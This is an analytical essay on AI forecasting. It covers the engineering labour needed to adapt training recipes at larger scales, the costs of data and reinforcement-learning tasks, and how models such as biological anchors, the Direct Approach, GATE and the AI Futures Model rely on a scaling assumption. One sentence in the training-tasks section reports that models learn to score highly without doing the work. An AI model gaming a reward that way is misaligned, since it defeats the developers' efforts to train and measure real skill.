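*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure. The team trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models, partly to check its recipe before using it on a model with 400 billion parameters. The first runs of the large model began well, but then the network sent tokens to the experts more and more unevenly, some experts collapsed, and the loss stopped falling. The team lowered the learning rate and made two other targeted changes, and each helped for a while before the problem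 came back. Short of time, it then made six changes at once, and the run succeeded. One was a new rule for balancing work between experts, which makes smaller adjustments as the experts' shares approach balance. The old rule adjusted each share by a fixed amount, so it could never settle. The team didn't have time to test the six changes separately, so we don't know which mattered.

The large run used only about seven times as much compute as the medium-sized one (estimated with C = 6ND), so a recipe that had passed its tests failed after less than one OOM of further scaling. Size may not have been the cause, though, because the large model also used 4 of 256 experts for each token, while the smaller ones used 8 of 128.

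Some adaptation gets easier with scale. The same team wanted its models to find facts in very long texts. The smallest model needed several rounds of changes to reach 0.864 on a test with texts of about 128,000 tokens. The largest scored 0.994 on texts twice as long and 0.976 on texts four times as long, although it had never trained on texts of that last length.

### More chips, more failures

A larger run usually needs more chips, so engineers have to change how they divide the work among them. Each split saves memory on a chip but makes the chips exchange more data. The K2 Team kept each layer whole in its smallest models, split each layer across two chips in its 32-billion-parameter model, and used eight chips per layer in its largest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, went from 16 to 60 servers, throughput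 fell by 22% until they changed how they divided the model. Loading the data took more than eight hours because processes were blocking one another, and some of the software did not yet support the new chips.

Larger clusters also have more hardware failures. Some are silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's figure of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, or one every nine days. At the same failure rate per chip, 160,000 chips would have one about every 22 hours. Developers have already automated much of the response. The K2 Team saved its model every 250 steps and treated restarts after hardware faults as routine. But each new generation of chips brings new faults. When Sirovatka and colleagues trained on newly released chips, they had to search through versions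 of their software for one that worked well.

### Data, practice tasks and tests

If each OOM requires 3.2 times as much text, a recipe that used 22 trillion tokens needs about 70 trillion for the next step, and the stock of human writing is limited. Developers increasingly use AI to generate the extra text. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pre-training tokens are synthetic, and Trinity Large's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion, mostly by selecting good web pages and having a model rephrase them. Generating this text takes both labour and computation, and FLOP counts for the final training run include neither.

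Reinforcement learning needs tasks. Mechanize, a company that sells them to AI developers, compares a task to a take-home test for a job applicant, with instructions, a place to work and a way to grade the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested retiring a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore have to keep replacing tasks as models improve. The interviewees found it hardest to increase the number of tasks without losing quality, partly because models learn to score highly without doing the work.

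Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task over its lifetime. Spending $1 billion on computation for reinforcement learning would therefore use about 417,000 tasks, which would cost between $83 million and $833 million to buy. At the same spending per task, ten times the computation would need about 4.2 million tasks and ten times the labour. The labour could grow less if developers use longer tasks or have AI write them, and Mechanize has an interest in developers spending more on tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* treats automatic generation as necessary because people cannot write thousands more tasks by hand for every domain.

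Post-training often has to change with model size too, and it was the part of the K2 Team's recipe that differed most between models. When the team applied its maths training to the smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, so the team alternated between maths and coding instead. The 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models needed an extra stage to stop them repeating themselves.

Finally, developers have to test whether each change still helps at the larger scale. Some changes that improve small models harm large ones, so researchers test them at a series of increasing sizes. One outside observer guesses that the last test before a full run usually uses at least 1% of the full run's compute. If so, the tests need about ten times as much compute each time the full run's compute grows tenfold.

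### What developers already spend

Developers already spend enough on data and training tasks to support a substantial industry. Epoch AI notes that the training-data supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data-related costs. Press reports cited by Barber and Denain say Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies founded to sell such environments. Some environments are copies of popular websites for models to practise on. These cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds. A detailed copy of a complex product can cost around $300,000. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year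 with American data-labelling firms.

If a year of one person's work costs $250,000, $1 billion pays for 4,000 person-years. Suppliers keep some of the money as profit, so the true number is lower, but probably still in the thousands.

Computation costs far more than data work. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If data work were limiting progress, a developer with that budget could pay for several times as much of it, provided the developer could find and manage the people.

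Developers may also get less from scale alone than they once did. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* says that to build an environment, one Mechanize engineer spends a week fixing one failure that somebody noticed in a leading model. It quotes Zhengdong Wang's remark that larger models used to bring bundles of new capabilities, whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one". If that is right, much of the apparent gain from scaling comes from labour, which grows with the number of skills developers want. Alternatively, developers may buy environments because they are a cheaper way to get skills that a larger model would have learned anyway.

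### Where adaptation ends

If a forecaster assumes that today's recipe is run at 1,000 times the scale with no labour to adapt it, the run may fail because the learning rate would be too high, the model might not fit on the chips, and the reinforcement-learning tasks would run out. Strictly excluding adaptation labour would also mean that Trinity Large's first recipe levels off at about 10^24 FLOP. The six changes to that recipe would then be worth an infinite amount of effective compute, which is an odd way to describe repairs that a team made in a hurry to get the loss falling again.

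Allowing unlimited labour causes the opposite problem. Early deep networks were hard to train because signals faded or grew out of control as they passed through many layers. Researchers solved this with residual connections, which let signals bypass layers, and with methods that keep signals at a steady size. Larger networks needed these changes, but the changes were also inventions. If inventions count as adaptation, the scaling assumption is true whenever researchers reach the target, whatever recipe they use.

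Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) considered whether runs of 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP could match human abilities over the following 20 to 50 years. In a parenthesis, it assumed no significant improvements in algorithms or methods "beyond the work required to train larger models". This exception depends on a change's purpose, so it covers resetting the learning rate for a larger model but not a trick that makes every model better at the same size. The distinction works well for most of the tasks above, but it doesn't limit how much work a larger model may require or how inventive that work may be.

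A forecaster could also state in advance how much labour the forecast allows, and compare the result with the curve fitted to smaller runs. A change that brings a run back to the curve would count as adaptation, and any gain beyond the curve as software progress. By these criteria, Trinity Large's new balancing rule is probably adaptation, since the team had tried it only briefly on very small models and used it to rescue the run.

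Data work is harder to classify because measurements of software progress already include the gains from better data. If a forecaster assumes that adapting the reference recipe includes improving its data, the reference gets better and the multiplier S should shrink. Otherwise, the forecast counts the same work twice.

### A hundred engineer-years per step

How much the labour matters depends on how fast it grows. Suppose adapting a recipe to ten times the compute takes 100 engineer-years today, and each later tenfold increase takes g times as much labour as the one before. The nth increase then takes 100 × g^(n−1) engineer-years.

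| Step | Total increase in compute | Cost if constant (g = 1) | Cost if it triples (g = 3) | Cost if it grows tenfold (g = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,700 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 | 8,100 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 24,300 | 10,000,000 |

If each OOM of scaling takes the same 100 engineer-years of labour, a team of 50 could do each one in two years, and a forecaster can ignore the labour. If the labour triples with each OOM, the first three still take only 1,300 engineer-years in total, but the sixth alone takes 24,300, or about 12,000 engineers working for two years. The same growth rate can therefore have little effect on a forecast that covers three OOMs but determine the result of one that covers six.

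Even if the labour needed triples with every tenfold increase in compute, developers might still be able to afford it. Labour would grow roughly as the square root of compute, so it would become a smaller share of total spending at each step unless compute gets much cheaper. Finding and organising that many skilled people would be harder than paying them.

Nobody has published a measurement of g, and it probably differs between kinds of work. For learning rates it may be close to 1, because methods such as μP let engineers reuse the results of one search at larger scales. For reinforcement-learning tasks it could approach 10 if developers keep using the same amount of compute on each task. If those tasks count as adaptation, the starting figure of 100 is also far too low, because developers already buy thousands of person-years of data work.

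### Who does the work

AI systems could supply much of this labour, and developers plan for them to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI. If a developer uses a fixed share of its computation to run AI engineers, and each engineer needs the same amount, then ten times the computation supports ten times as many engineers. That is more than enough if the need for labour triples and just enough if it grows tenfold. The margin could be smaller, because more capable systems may each need more computation.

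Some forecasters leave labour out of their models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on past progress and on the compute available for experiments. The paper justifies this by saying that compute may be the main bottleneck and that the assumption keeps the model simple. In such a model, a shortage of engineers cannot slow progress, however fast the labour needed to adapt a recipe grows.

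Experiments do limit what extra labour can achieve. The loss spikes that caused more than forty restarts in the largest K2-Horizon run came about 200,000 steps in, and no number of engineers could have studied them without training a model that far. Sirovatka and colleagues had six plausible repairs but not enough time to find out which ones worked, and a thousand AI engineers would have had to share the same chips to test them.

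If a recipe needs a new idea to scale, more labour helps only if it finds that idea. The Trinity team began with standard remedies, and the failure returned after each one. A larger team could have tried more learning rates, but if the old balancing rule was the cause, someone still had to think of a different rule. A large number of AI researchers might well do that, and might find much bigger ideas too. A forecast based on scaling the old recipe could then give the right date even though that recipe would never have reached the target.

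## Where the assumption enters the main forecasting models

A forecasting model needs a formula that converts an amount of compute into a level of capability, and the scaling assumption usually enters through that formula. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* defends the idea behind such formulas, arguing that useful compute is the most important driver of AI progress and that performance on broad measures is likely to become fairly predictable. The article claims this predictability only for short time horizons, but the best-known forecasting models apply it across much larger gaps in compute, spanning four orders of magnitude in one case and more than fourteen in another.

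### Biological anchors

Cotra's forecast has four inputs: the compute that 2020 methods would need to train transformative AI, the rate at which algorithms improve, the price of hardware, and the amount a developer will spend on one training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × FLOP per dollar × S ≥ R,

where R is the requirement with 2020 methods and S is the software multiplier relative to 2020.

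Most of the uncertainty is in R. For the hypotheses based on brain-sized networks,

R = F × H × D.

F is the number of FLOP the network uses per second of experience, H is the number of seconds it needs before it gets useful feedback, and D is the number of samples training takes, each H seconds long. With round figures of 10^16 for F and 10^15 for D, their product, R, is 10^31 FLOP if H is one second and about 3 × 10^38 FLOP if H is a year.

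Nobody had trained a network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, so Cotra estimated D by extending the trend in how much data networks need as they get bigger. This step relies on the scaling assumption. The trend has to hold up to that size, and a network trained this way has to be capable enough to transform the economy.

Cotra's framework treats the second of these as uncertain. It lets a user assign a probability that no amount of compute would be enough for transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. If a user sets this at 10%, the forecast probability of transformative AI never rises above 90%, however cheap compute becomes.

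### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2021 that this approach estimates the computation needed for a method that nobody will use. He expected the first transformative system to come from an approach that researchers had not yet found, not from training a brain-sized version of a 2020 network. Because the new approach would use computation differently, he argued, its requirements can't be estimated from those of the known method or from the amount of computing that a brain does.

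Defenders of the approach reply that the model already accounts for better methods, because S lowers the requirement every year. If R is 10^35 FLOP and S doubles every two and a half years, then by 2045 S is about 1,000 and the requirement has fallen to 10^32 FLOP. On this view, R is only the starting point of the calculation, and the forecast describes a system that developers build in 2045 with that year's methods.

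The reply works if new methods keep improving efficiency at roughly the past rate. But researchers measure that rate on things an older method has already done, and Yudkowsky's objection concerns something no method has done yet. If a new method were three times as efficient as the old one on today's tests but a million times as efficient at the level of transformative AI, a forecaster who used the measured gain would overestimate the compute required by more than five orders of magnitude.

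Yudkowsky does not dispute one part of the scaling assumption, that a brain-sized network might well succeed with an enormous amount of compute. But he denies that taking this amount and reducing it steadily each year predicts anything about the system developers will actually build. This conflicts with the claim that progress follows the fitted curve. He also expects developers to use a new method rather than adapt an old one. Defenders of the assumption can accept this, because the assumption doesn't require anyone to use the old method. They must still hold that the old method would reach very high capabilities with some finite amount of compute, and that the distance between its curve and the curves of newer methods changes in a regular way.

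In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues judge that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have done surprisingly well. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used such estimates around 2000, long before the Transformer, to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec, another pioneer of the method, predicted 2010 and later changed this to 2040. This record is weak evidence that the estimates have some predictive value, because three forecasters are a small sample and Moravec's 30-year revision shows that the method can produce very different dates.

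### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach is based on text instead of the brain. Its inputs are a scaling law for loss, the length of text a model must write convincingly, and forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. The reasoning is that if a judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human experts, the model can do the thinking that goes into a paper.

The scaling law gives the length of text at which a judge could tell the difference. If L₀ is the true unpredictability of human writing, and we measure loss with natural logarithms, then each token gives an ideal judge L − L₀ units of evidence on average. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3 units. The judge therefore needs

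n = 3 / (L − L₀) = (3/a) · C^α

tokens, using the scaling law L = L₀ + a·C^(−α). People need more text than an ideal judge, so the method includes a correction for them. With an exponent α of 0.15, a model that stays convincing for ten times as long takes about 6.7 OOMs more compute.

To find the compute requirement, the forecaster sets n to the length of a paper and solves for C. The equation always has a finite solution because the formula lets the loss get arbitrarily close to L₀. But researchers estimate L₀ by fitting a curve to the runs of one recipe, and that recipe may have its own limit. Suppose its loss levels off 0.01 above the true irreducible loss, a gap of about half a per cent of the 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues used. An ideal judge would then always spot the model after about 300 tokens, and no amount of compute would produce a convincing paper with that recipe.

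The result is a soft upper bound, so Epoch AI's interactive tool scales the compute requirement to get a central estimate. The upper bound is a partial answer to Yudkowsky, because a better training method could only lower the requirement. But the bound still depends on today's method working, since a method that levels off too early gives no bound.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

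Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both estimate a single threshold. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), which the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published, instead tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% of tasks to 100% requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the median simulation, that transition takes three years, so effective compute grows more than 20-fold a year.

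Growth is this fast partly because AI speeds up its own development. The inputs to this growth are investment, hardware research and software research. As AI takes over more research tasks, it adds to the research effort. This raises S and therefore effective compute, which allows AI to perform still more tasks.

The feedback also makes the scaling assumption harder to test. If physical compute and the software multiplier each grow 100-fold, effective compute grows 10,000-fold, but the largest training run is only 100 times as large as before. The model's prediction that AI can then do every cognitive task depends on what the original training recipe would have achieved with 100 times the compute of that run.

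Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a similar account of AI development with a model of the whole economy. Its inputs are investment in chips, hardware research and software research. Software improves according to

(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ · Λ(S),

where I is spending on software research and θ, φ and λ are constants. A positive φ makes each further gain harder. The factor Λ(S) falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches a maximum that the user sets, because algorithms probably can't improve forever. S starts at 1, so the reference recipe is whatever developers use at the start of the simulation.

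The share of tasks that AI can automate is then

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ) / Δ,

where C is effective training compute, f₀ is the share at the start, T is the effective compute that full automation takes, and Δ is the number of OOMs between the first new automation and the last. Below this range f stays at f₀, and above T it equals 1. To take some invented values, let T be 10^36 FLOP, Δ be 4 and f₀ be 10%. Automation starts to rise at 10^32 FLOP, reaches 55% at 10^34 and is complete at 10^36. Every OOM in between adds 22.5 percentage points.

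Developers can also use more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. In one of *GATE*'s examples, running a model with 100 times as much compute is worth training it with ten times as much, so a system trained with 10^30 FLOP can do what would otherwise take 10^31. Most such techniques, used alone, can replace only one or two orders of magnitude of training compute, and the hardest tasks require a larger training run.

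The scaling assumption enters through T, which users can make as large as they like but must keep finite. Once C exceeds T, AI can do everything. The formula has no equivalent of Cotra's option that no amount of compute would be enough. The maximum on S can't represent that option, because it limits how much developers can save by improving their algorithms, while a training recipe that levels off would limit what effective compute can achieve.

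Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and leaves out both how improvements vary with scale and the supply and quality of data. *GATE* still treats effective compute as a sufficient statistic for AI capability, meaning that you need no other information about how developers trained a system to predict what it can do. This is a much stronger claim than that compute is a good predictor.

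### A power law for time horizons

The November 2025 model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the link to capability more explicit. Its inputs are training compute and the compute that developers use for experiments. Its measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. The first equation is

Y = F(AC),

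where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the software multiplier (written S above), and F is some unknown function. The second describes algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · Q^λ,

where Q is experimental compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. When training compute grows at the same rate g, the growth rate of the time horizon is

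γ · (1 + λ/β) · g,

where γ is the percentage increase in Y from a 1% increase in effective compute. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. The researchers, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, infer that γ was constant too, which makes F a power law: Y is proportional to (AC)^γ. If so, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

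The derivation uses the scaling assumption twice. All recipes must share the same F, so that a better algorithm shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. F must also remain a power law beyond the range of the data, which the researchers say they cannot guarantee.

They tested the idea on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with much the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for differences in how efficiently the developers had balanced parameters and data. This is some evidence for parallel curves, but both families date from 2024, so the test doesn't show whether a much older or newer recipe would have the same slope.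 The researchers also inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them.

The estimated γ is about 0.45, so each OOM of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, would take 4.9 OOMs, which is more than the range of the test. The points also level off slightly at the top. A version of the model in which γ falls as compute grows fits the data a little better, and in that version the same slowdown in compute causes longer delays.

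### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model links effective compute to coding and the quality of research decisions, and links these back to software progress, so errors in one part can spread to the others. Its inputs are forecasts of human labour and of the compute a leading developer uses for training, experiments and running AI coders. It defines effective compute as E = C × S, the training compute a developer would need, using the present-day training process, to match the best models of a given date.

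That definition makes sense only if engineers may adjust the process as it grows, but it doesn't mention these adjustments or limit how large they can be.

**Coding.** The share of coding tasks that AI can automate is a logistic function of log E, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

f(E) = 1.05 / (1 + (E/E_mid)^(−v)), up to a maximum of 1.

E_mid is the midpoint of the curve and v sets its steepness. The 1.05 sets the curve's ceiling at 105%, so it reaches 100% at a finite E. The AI Futures Project chose a ceiling above 100% because one of exactly 100% would mean that people stay better at some coding tasks however large E gets, which it considers unrealistic.

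METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the model from 33 parameters to 8. It uses a ceiling of 100% and applies the curve to AI research and development as a whole. The table compares the two ceilings with v set to one third, which is within METR's range.

| OOMs of effective compute above the midpoint | Share automated, ceiling of 105% | Share automated, ceiling of 100% |
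|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 100% | 96% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% |

The curves are close together at first. But with the higher ceiling, AI automates everything after 3.9 OOMs, while with the lower one it takes about 6 OOMs to reach 99% and never reaches 100%. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. We can't use data on partial automation to tell which ceiling is right, because the curves differ most in a range no AI has reached. By choosing a ceiling above 100%, the AI Futures Project assumes that today's training methods would automate all coding with some finite amount of compute.

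The forecasters rely partly on METR's time horizon to set the level of effective compute needed for the Automated Coder. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon should go to infinity at some finite level of effective compute. Under the power law of Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon is finite at every finite level. The difference matters because, according to METR, changing only the parameter that controls how sharply the trend bends upwards could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

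**Experiments.** Next, the model combines human and AI coding labour. More work on one task can only slightly make up for a lack of work on another, so the tasks that AI can't do limit the total. If AI did 90% of tasks in unlimited quantity and all the human coders moved to the other 10%, the formula would give about 32 times as much coding labour. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, so the model then takes roughly the square root, which leaves a factor of about 5.6. Coding labour and compute together determine X, the rate at which the developer runs experiments, and more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other.

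**Research taste.** Taste is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Under the model's original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. An AI's position on this scale rises linearly with log E, so its taste is a power of E. For example, if an AI gained two standard deviations with every OOM, its taste would be multiplied by 2.3 each time, making taste T proportional to E^0.37.

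The forecasters based the speed of improvement on how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other areas. Beyond that range, they extrapolate both how good the reference recipe would become and how much a given improvement would be worth. At nine standard deviations above the median, the model's formula makes an AI's choice of experiments roughly 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's. A researcher who discussed the model with its developers had no idea whether the formula still holds at that level. The model includes upper limits on taste, but they make little difference near the human range.

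**Software progress.** Taste and experiments then determine how fast the software multiplier grows:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X.

A higher S raises E, which raises both coding automation and taste, so S grows faster. Suppose AI has automated all research and the developer gets no more compute. If X stays constant and T is proportional to S^m, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). When m is greater than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates without more hardware. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, progress accelerated in this way in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, each doubling of research speed took about 20% longer than the last.

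In this loop, an error in the assumed link between E and capability affects the forecast of later progress as well as of the milestone itself. For instance, if taste stopped improving beyond some level of E, S would grow more slowly and every subsequent milestone would arrive later.

Software also supplies most of the progress towards advanced AI in most of the simulations. In most runs of METR's simplified model, the software multiplier grows between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold by 2035. Matching the AI systems of 2035 with the recipe of early 2026 would therefore take 1,000 to 10 million times as much compute as developers actually used to train them. Kokotajlo expects paradigm shifts soon after AI greatly accelerates research, so in his view part of this multiplier would come from methods that today's recipe doesn't contain. METR's forecast also doesn't rely on a single kind of scaling.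 METR notes that developers have already scaled pre-training, two kinds of reinforcement learning and the compute for running models, and that one or two more such dimensions could keep progress going.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began displaying the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default instead of effective compute. One reason was that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The new display changes little in the calculation, however, because the model converts one into the other with a straight line:

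ECI = p + q · log E,

where p and q are constants. The forecasters set them so that today's effective compute and its growth rate match today's ECI score and the rate at which it is rising. Every OOM still adds the same number of points, at any level of capability.

### Simulating the training run

The August 2026 update also changed how the forecasting model treats better algorithms. In the original version, effective compute was current training compute times current S, so discovering a better algorithm immediately made the best AI more capable. In reality, the developer has to train a new AI with the algorithm to get most of the benefit. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading AI's training run, which makes takeoff (the period between the Automated Coder and superintelligence) somewhat slower.

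The delay matters most when software is improving quickly. Suppose a training run takes three months and uses the algorithms available when it starts. The finished model is behind the newest algorithms by a factor of 1.2 if S doubles once a year, but by a factor of 8 if S doubles every month. In the second case, the AIs doing the research are much less capable than the original formula implied.

A fixed delay also rules out the most extreme outcome in the equations. If the AIs doing research at time t learned from algorithms that were available τ months earlier, the simplified feedback loop becomes

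dS/dt = S(t)^(1−β) · S(t−τ)^m.

Without the delay, S would reach infinity in finite time whenever m is greater than β, unless some other limit stopped it first. With the delay, the AIs at work during any period of τ months use algorithms that researchers found before the period began. Their taste is bounded throughout that period, so S can grow enormously but can't become infinite. Developers could shorten the delay with shorter runs, but a one-month run uses only a third of the compute of a three-month run on the same chips.

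*GATE* already included a delay of this kind. Its training runs build up effective compute over time, so a better algorithm increases the value only of compute used after the developer finds it. The AI Futures Project made its change partly to study policies that would slow AI development by reducing the compute available, since a developer with fewer chips takes longer to complete the same run. Although the simulated run uses the newest algorithms, the model still converts its result into the compute that the present-day training process would need to match it, and assumes that some amount would be enough.

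## Algorithms whose benefit grows with scale

A single software multiplier, S, works only if the performance curves of the old and new recipes are parallel. If a new method makes the curve steeper, its advantage grows with compute, so a multiplier measured in small runs is too low for large ones.

### What a change of slope does to the multiplier

Suppose recipe A's loss, above the irreducible part, is a_A·C^(−α_A), and recipe B's is a_B·C^(−α_B). A model trained with recipe B and compute C matches one trained with A and compute E when

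a_A·E^(−α_A) = a_B·C^(−α_B).

Solving for E and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

G(C) = k·C^(α_B/α_A − 1), where k = (a_A/a_B)^(1/α_A).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and G is the constant k, which a forecaster can use as S. If they differ, G changes with C, so no single number describes the improvement.

Even a small difference between the exponents matters. If α_A is 0.10 and α_B is 0.12, G grows as C^0.2. If A needs three times as much compute to match B at 10^20 FLOP, it needs 30 times as much at 10^25 FLOP and 300 times as much at 10^30.

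The exponents can also differ so that B's curve is flatter than A's. The gain then shrinks as compute grows, and beyond some scale the old recipe works better. An improvement whose gain grows or shrinks with compute is called a scale-dependent algorithm.

### LSTMs and Transformers in small experiments

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a well-known estimate that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced that gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid its modern features one at a time. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps signals at a steady size, had been equivalent to using 1.87 times the compute. A better optimiser was equivalent to 1.67 times and a newer way of encoding word positions to 1.44 times, while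 changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested still gave a total below 100-fold.

That is far short of 22,000, so the team examined whether gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the runs used about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17. The team also trained a "Retro" Transformer, with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form.

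The modern and Retro Transformers had almost parallel curves, so a constant multiplier describes the difference between them well. The LSTM's curve was clearly flatter than the Transformer's. The team has published two sets of figures for this comparison. The total of 6,930 also appears in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Earlier version | Revised version |
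|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| The same, at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | 29 |
| The same, extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to early Transformer, extrapolated to 2023 levels | 725 | 352 |
| Correcting the split between parameters and text, 2023 levels | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All improvements, 2012–2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

The correction in the fifth row is the change from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain using the two scaling laws instead of running experiments. The two rules work about equally well near the scale of Kaplan's own experiments, and the Chinchilla rule's advantage grows as compute increases beyond that scale. So an improvement can be scale-dependent without changing the exponent of a scaling law. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before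 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer followed.

In the revised version, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. These two changes, which became more valuable as training runs grew, could therefore explain most of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new algorithms.

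The earlier version extended the extrapolation to 2025 and reached a total efficiency gain of about 21,400-fold since 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the gain would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM. The 155-fold estimate is also uncertain. One passage in the earlier version gives only a 20-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with a measured gain of 26-fold from the Transformer alone at a smaller scale.

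Scale dependence also explains how the rate of progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year without changing the design. The developer's algorithms improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary dense Transformer. The second rate is zero because the researchers treat the advantage of mixture-of-experts over the dense Transformer as a constant factor of two.

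### Gains that fail to multiply

Multiplying separately measured improvements overstated the gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer by a factor of nearly three. Between the Retro and modern Transformers, the same method predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a component works best with the others it was designed for. Putting one old component into a modern network may do more damage than replacing all of them at once, so testing components one at a time would make each look too important. The size of the effect depends on how the team analyzes its data, though. The figure of 1.33 comes from the fitted scaling curves, while individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

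### Objections to the extrapolation

The earlier version of the paper extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, which meant extending the Transformer's curve five orders of magnitude beyond its largest run and the LSTM's about six. Epoch AI points out that the relationship between gains and scale might itself change with scale. The paper's extrapolated estimate changed substantially between versions. The revised version includes LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million, and its estimate of the Transformer's advantage in 2023 is half as large, although the measured gains at small scale rose slightly.

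The comparison may also have favored the Transformer. The team tuned learning rates with equal effort for both, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. On the other hand, the networks read only 128 tokens at a time, so the comparison leaves out any advantage that Transformers have on long texts.

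A more basic objection is that the experiments leave out data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates for better data too uncertain to include in their total, which is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain. They put the gain from better data at no more than threefold and the gain from better ways of splitting text into tokens at about 1.7-fold. If these gains multiply, they would account for most of that difference. But scale dependence can't explain every recent gain. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data seems a likelier cause.

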